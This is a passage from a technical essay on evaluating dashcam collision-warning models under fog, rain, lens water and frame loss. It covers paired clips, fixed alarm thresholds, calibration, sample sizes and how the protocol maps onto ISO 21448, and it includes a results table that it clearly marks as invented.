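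The same method would work for dashcam video, with two changes. First, a driving test needs at least one level beyond the current range, which leaves out the worst tenth of real weather, where a warning system is most likely to fail. Second, the statistics should include how contrast changes with distance and how long a blemish stays in the same place. Without the distance measure, a flat grey filter could match the contrast and saturation of real fog while affecting near and distant cars equally.

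Lane markings could be used to estimate visibility in natural fog clips. By Koschmieder's law, the difference in brightness between the paint and the road is multiplied by exp(−βd) at distance d, where β is the fog's attenuation coefficient. If the difference at 40 metres is 55% of the difference at 20 metres, then exp(−20β) = 0.55, which gives a β of 0.03 and a visibility of 100 metres. Worn paint or uneven light would spoil a single measurement, but an average over a clip could be accurate enough to sort the clips by visibility. Testers could then compare natural and simulated fog at the same visibility.

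Even artificial rain made of real water needs this check. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites two European test facilities where measurements differed a good deal from the settings.

| Facility | Setting (mm/h) | Measured (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 |
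| PAVIN | 101 | 83 |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 |

By the rain formula given earlier, rain of 50 mm an hour reduces visibility to about 700 metres, and 31.2 mm an hour only to about 960. A car that passes at the "50 mm" setting has therefore passed an easier test than the one recorded on its certificate. Rainfall also varied within the 2.4 by 7.2 metre area that Xia and colleagues measured, so they rate each path through the rain separately.

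Matching statistics makes a simulation plausible but doesn't validate it. Hasan and Peng warn that their ranking of models in simulated weather may not hold in real weather, and the reversals in GRAPE-Bench justify the warning.

### Add natural clips from the same cameras

So each condition also needs real footage, with accidents and normal driving recorded by the same cameras. If the rainy crashes came from one source and the rainy commutes from another, a model could tell the crashes from the commutes by picture quality, as probably happens on CCD. The best match for footage of a crash in the rain is footage of normal driving from the same car in the same shower, some minutes earlier.

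Impact sensors or insurance claims should supply the accidents, and not an anticipation model, which helped to choose those in the BADAS-2.0 test.

### Fix the alarm threshold in clear weather

The testers now choose one alarm threshold, using clear-weather drives that appear nowhere else in the test. They might take the lowest threshold that gives no more than one false alarm an hour. They then keep that threshold fixed for the rest of the test.

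A dashcam on the road uses the threshold it was sold with, so a robustness test should too. Average precision (AP) hides a change that raises or lowers every score together, and so does choosing the best threshold for each condition afterwards. A manufacturer can set a different threshold for fog, but the test must then include the software that recognises fog and count its mistakes.

### Report five results for each condition

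| Result | How to count it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per hour | separate alarms in continuous normal driving; alarms less than ten seconds apart count as one | this is what a driver has to put up with |
| Recall at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 s | share of all accidents for which the alarm has sounded by then | a late warning may be useless |
| Lead time | median over all accidents, with a miss as zero | leaving out misses can favour a weaker model |
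| Calibration | what a given score means in each condition | a shift in the scores causes misses or false alarms |
| Paired change | each degraded clip against its own clean version | differences between clips cancel out |

The test measures recall using the three intervals from Zhao and colleagues and, as in their protocol, counts an alarm only if it comes after the danger has begun. Annotators should mark when the danger begins in the clean clip and use the same time for every degraded copy, so that the results include the warning time lost to fog.

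A model is well calibrated if an accident follows in about 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7. It can be well calibrated for only one mix of accident and non-accident clips. If half the clips contain an accident, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3. For the bad driver in the earlier example, who has an accident in one five-second window out of 263,000, the same evidence would mean a chance of about 1 in 113,000. A test can check whether 0.7 means the same in fog as in sunshine, provided every condition has the same mix of clips, but it can't easily check whether the score is right for the road. The quickest check is the average score, which should be close to 0.5 if half the clips contain an accident. A fuller check groups the clips by score and compares each group's average score with its share of accidents.

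Pairing each clear clip with a foggy version of itself reduces the footage a test needs. Suppose the model raises an alarm only in the clear version for 12% of accidents and, by chance, only in the foggy version for another 2%, so that recall falls from 0.80 to 0.70. With 246 pairs, the margin of error on that fall is about 4.5 points. With 246 clear clips and 246 unrelated foggy ones, it is 7.6 points, and matching the precision of the pairs would take nearly three times as many clips. Clips filmed in natural fog have no clear version, so they can't be used for this paired comparison.

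Averages over all kinds of driving can mislead as well. *When and How Severely* (2026) sets a separate limit on sensor noise for each of six driving scenarios. A single limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four of them. A warning system could similarly work in fog in slow traffic but fail in fog on a motorway, so a test should report the two separately wherever there are enough clips.

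### Separate danger the model missed from danger the image did not show

Missed accidents can need different remedies. If the other car was visible in the fog and the model gave it a low score, more foggy training footage might help. If the car wasn't visible in the footage, only another sensor or a lower speed would help.

ObsDriveBench, by Yan and colleagues, has a suitable labelling scheme, which marks each object as fully, partly or not observable to each sensor. For anticipation, annotators would give the dangerous road user one of these labels at 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. They should see each clip only up to the moment being labelled, mixed in with normal clips, because people who know that a lorry is about to emerge from the fog tend to think they can already see it. In simulated fog, testers can also calculate the remaining contrast directly.

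If a model often raises the alarm for dangers that nobody can find in the picture, it's probably reacting to the weather. Some of these alarms may still be correct, because a camera may record a contrast too faint for people to see.

Hasan and Peng faced a similar problem because some of their corruptions hide people. They removed hidden people, typically about 9% of the total, from the correct count so that no program lost points for missing them. This is fair for comparing programs, but a driver hit by a car that was hidden in the footage still got no warning. Recall should therefore include every accident, with the reasons for the misses listed beside it.

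### Test whether the system knows it can't see

Tesla's detection software failed in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed. To test how well software detects camera faults, engineers need faults whose beginning and end they know. The free toolkit from Possenti and colleagues has 41 routines for creating camera faults at four severities. It inserts each fault in unbroken runs of frames and labels every frame with the fault's type, its severity and the part of the sensor affected. The paper includes examples of the faults but no results for software that detects them.

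With those labels, testers can measure how often the system reports an impairment, how long it takes to do so, and how soon it recovers afterwards. Delay matters because a car at 90 km/h travels 50 metres in two seconds.

The earlier steps determine when the system should give notice that it is impaired. If recall at 1.0 second falls below the agreed limit once visibility drops under 120 metres, the system should report itself impaired whenever visibility is below that distance. A system that reported itself impaired in every shower would easily pass this part of the test, so the report should also include the number of needless notices per hour and the share of driving time for which the system was available.

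A dashcam can only tell the driver. A system that controls the car can slow down, and testers can check whether it slows down enough. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, the detector assumed earlier finds a stationary car at 27 metres. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the car then brakes at 7 m/s², the highest safe speed v satisfies

1.5v + v²/14 = 27

which gives 11.6 metres a second, or about 42 km/h. On a wet road it would be lower.

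### How many accidents the test needs

Suppose the true recall is 0.80. With n independent accident clips, the 95% margin of error is about

e = 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / n)

| Accident clips | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 13 | ±22 points |
| 25 | ±16 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 246 | ±5 points |
| 984 | ±2.5 points |

A margin of 5 points therefore requires 246 accidents for each condition and for each severity level within it. DAD's test set has 13 accidents that involve the camera car, across all weather conditions. The formula is only approximate for a set this small, but if a model caught 10 of the 13, an exact calculation would put its true recall anywhere between 46% and 95%.

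Crashes in fog are rare. In the written California accident reports that Guan and colleagues used, 28 of the 584 weather entries are rain and 2 are fog. At those rates, it would take about 5,100 reports to find 246 crashes in rain and about 72,000 to find 246 in fog. Two entries are too few to estimate the fog rate precisely, so the number of reports needed for fog could be anywhere from 20,000 to 600,000. A foggier region would need fewer, but a test would also need video of the crashes.

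Measuring the false-alarm rate requires hours of driving rather than a set of crashes. Estimating it to within 20% takes about 96 false alarms, or 96 hours of driving in the tested condition if there is one an hour. One wet windscreen can cause a series of alarms, so those hours should come from many cars and many showers.

### Near-misses and simulated crashes

Near-misses are the obvious substitute for crashes. Nexar's public training set includes many, and the training data for BADAS-2.0 includes 34,900 hard-braking events. Wang and colleagues' VLALERT paper cites work showing that recordings of ordinary driving can reveal unsafe behaviour without crash labels, which would further increase the supply.

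Testing on near-misses introduces a bias that is worst in fog. In a near-miss, somebody usually saw the danger in time to prevent a crash. The test set therefore leaves out crashes in which nobody saw anything until the impact, which are the kind fog causes. As a result, a model tested on near-misses will look better in fog than it is.

Clips should end before the driver reacts. Once the driver brakes, the nose of the car dips and the traffic ahead stops getting closer, so a model could detect the braking instead of the danger. A near-miss also has no moment of impact, so testers have to estimate when the collision would have happened before they can calculate a lead time.

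Simulated crashes have neither problem. The same collision can run in clear air and in fog of any thickness, and the simulator provides the distance to every object. Goldshmidt and colleagues use both substitutes to test the paths that BADAS-3.0 plans. One benchmark replays Euro NCAP's collision-avoidance scenarios in simulation, and the other uses real dashcam collisions and near-misses. Both test whether a planned path avoids the collision. To test warnings, they would also need examples of normal driving and an alarm threshold.

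Simulated footage looks artificial, and a model may do badly on it even in clear weather. Testers should first check that the model's clear-weather results on simulated footage resemble those on real video, and then use the simulation only to measure how performance changes from clear weather to fog. People also drive more slowly in real fog, and replaying the same crash in simulated fog leaves this out.

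Xia and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for rain. Road tests are the most realistic, but testers can't control the weather. Virtual tests are cheap and repeatable but differ from reality, and test tracks fall in between. For fog, the most feasible combination is probably 246 real clear-weather crashes with simulated fog added, plus as many crashes in natural fog as researchers can find. With 25 natural fog crashes, the margin is 16 points, so the test can still detect a large failure.

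### An invented example

**The model and all the figures in this table are invented.** Each condition has 246 accident clips, 246 normal clips and 100 hours of continuous normal driving. Fog, water on the glass and lost frames are simulated on the clear footage, and the last column is for natural rain.

| Result | Limit | Clear | Fog, 300 m | Fog, 100 m | Water on glass | Lost frames | Natural rain |
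|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | none | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| False alarms per hour | 1 or fewer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | **9** | **14** | **6** |
| Recall at 0.5 s | none | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Recall at 1.0 s | 0.70 or more | 0.80 | 0.75 | **0.48** | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Recall at 1.5 s | none | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Median lead time (s) | none | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
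| Average score | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.47 | **0.35** | **0.62** | **0.60** | **0.61** |
| Paired change in recall at 1.0 s | none | – | −5 points | −32 points | +6 points | +3 points | no clean version |
| Missed at 1.0 s, danger visible | none | 25 | 34 | 78 | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Missed at 1.0 s, danger not shown | none | 24 | 27 | 50 | 24 | 28 | 26 |
| Driver told of impairment | 90% or more, if another limit fails | 0% | 1% | **4%** | **31%** | **12%** | **22%** |

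AP never falls by more than three points, so a paper that reported only the first row could fairly call the model robust. But on the measures in the other rows, the model passes only in clear weather and light fog, and it fails in two opposite ways in the remaining conditions.

Thick fog lowers the model's scores for all clips. The accident clips still rank above the normal ones, which keeps AP high, but many no longer reach the warning threshold. The model gives 79 fewer warnings at 1.0 second than it did on the same clips without fog. Annotators could see the danger in 53 of those cases, so training on foggy footage might recover those warnings. In the other 26, annotators couldn't find the danger, and only another sensor or a lower speed would help, unless the camera recorded a contrast too faint for people to see.

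Water on the glass raises the scores. Recall improves and warnings come earlier, which would look like an advantage in a test that used only accident clips, but the driver gets nine false alarms an hour instead of fewer than one. Natural rain produces much the same pattern, which is some evidence that the simulated water is realistic. The driver is seldom told about either kind of failure.

### What ISO 21448 asks about triggering conditions

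Carmakers already have a standard for hazards that arise when nothing is broken: ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). Its central concept is the triggering condition, a specific condition of a driving situation that exposes a weakness in the system and so causes a harmful reaction. In ISO's example, an automatic braking system brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, and the weakness is poor recognition. For a dashcam, fog would be the triggering condition and limited detection range would be the weakness.

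*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the work as a systematic search for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, followed by tests, a safety argument, and monitoring after release. Most steps of the protocol correspond to clauses in the standard.

| Step of the protocol | Clause of ISO 21448 |
|---|---|
| conditions covered | 5, specification and design |
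| limits in the results table | 6.5, acceptance criteria |
| choice of weather and faults | 7.3, weaknesses and triggering conditions |
| results for each condition | 7.4, acceptability of the response; 10.3, sensing verification |
| slowing down or telling the driver | 8.3.3, functional restrictions; 8.3.4, handing over authority |
| long drives in natural weather | 11, unknown scenarios |

The standard is a framework for an argument and sets no pass marks. ISO suggests, for example, that a maker could use a maximum number of incidents per hour as an acceptance criterion, but does not specify the number. The protocol could supply the measurements for such an argument, but it could not determine how much risk is acceptable.

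It also covers less than the standard in some respects. Clause 11 concerns hazards that nobody has thought of, which a list of known corruptions can't find, though long natural drives might reveal a few. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention because the system seems reliable, and recorded clips can't test that.

ISO 21448 excludes electronic faults, which ISO 26262 covers. Possenti and colleagues therefore assign weather to ISO 21448 and hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262. A dashcam test should include both kinds of problem, because a driver can't tell which standard covers a missing warning.

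The standard covers only systems installed in series-production vehicles, so it may not apply to an add-on dashcam, though it could apply to the same software built in by a carmaker. That scope might change, since the British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is under review.
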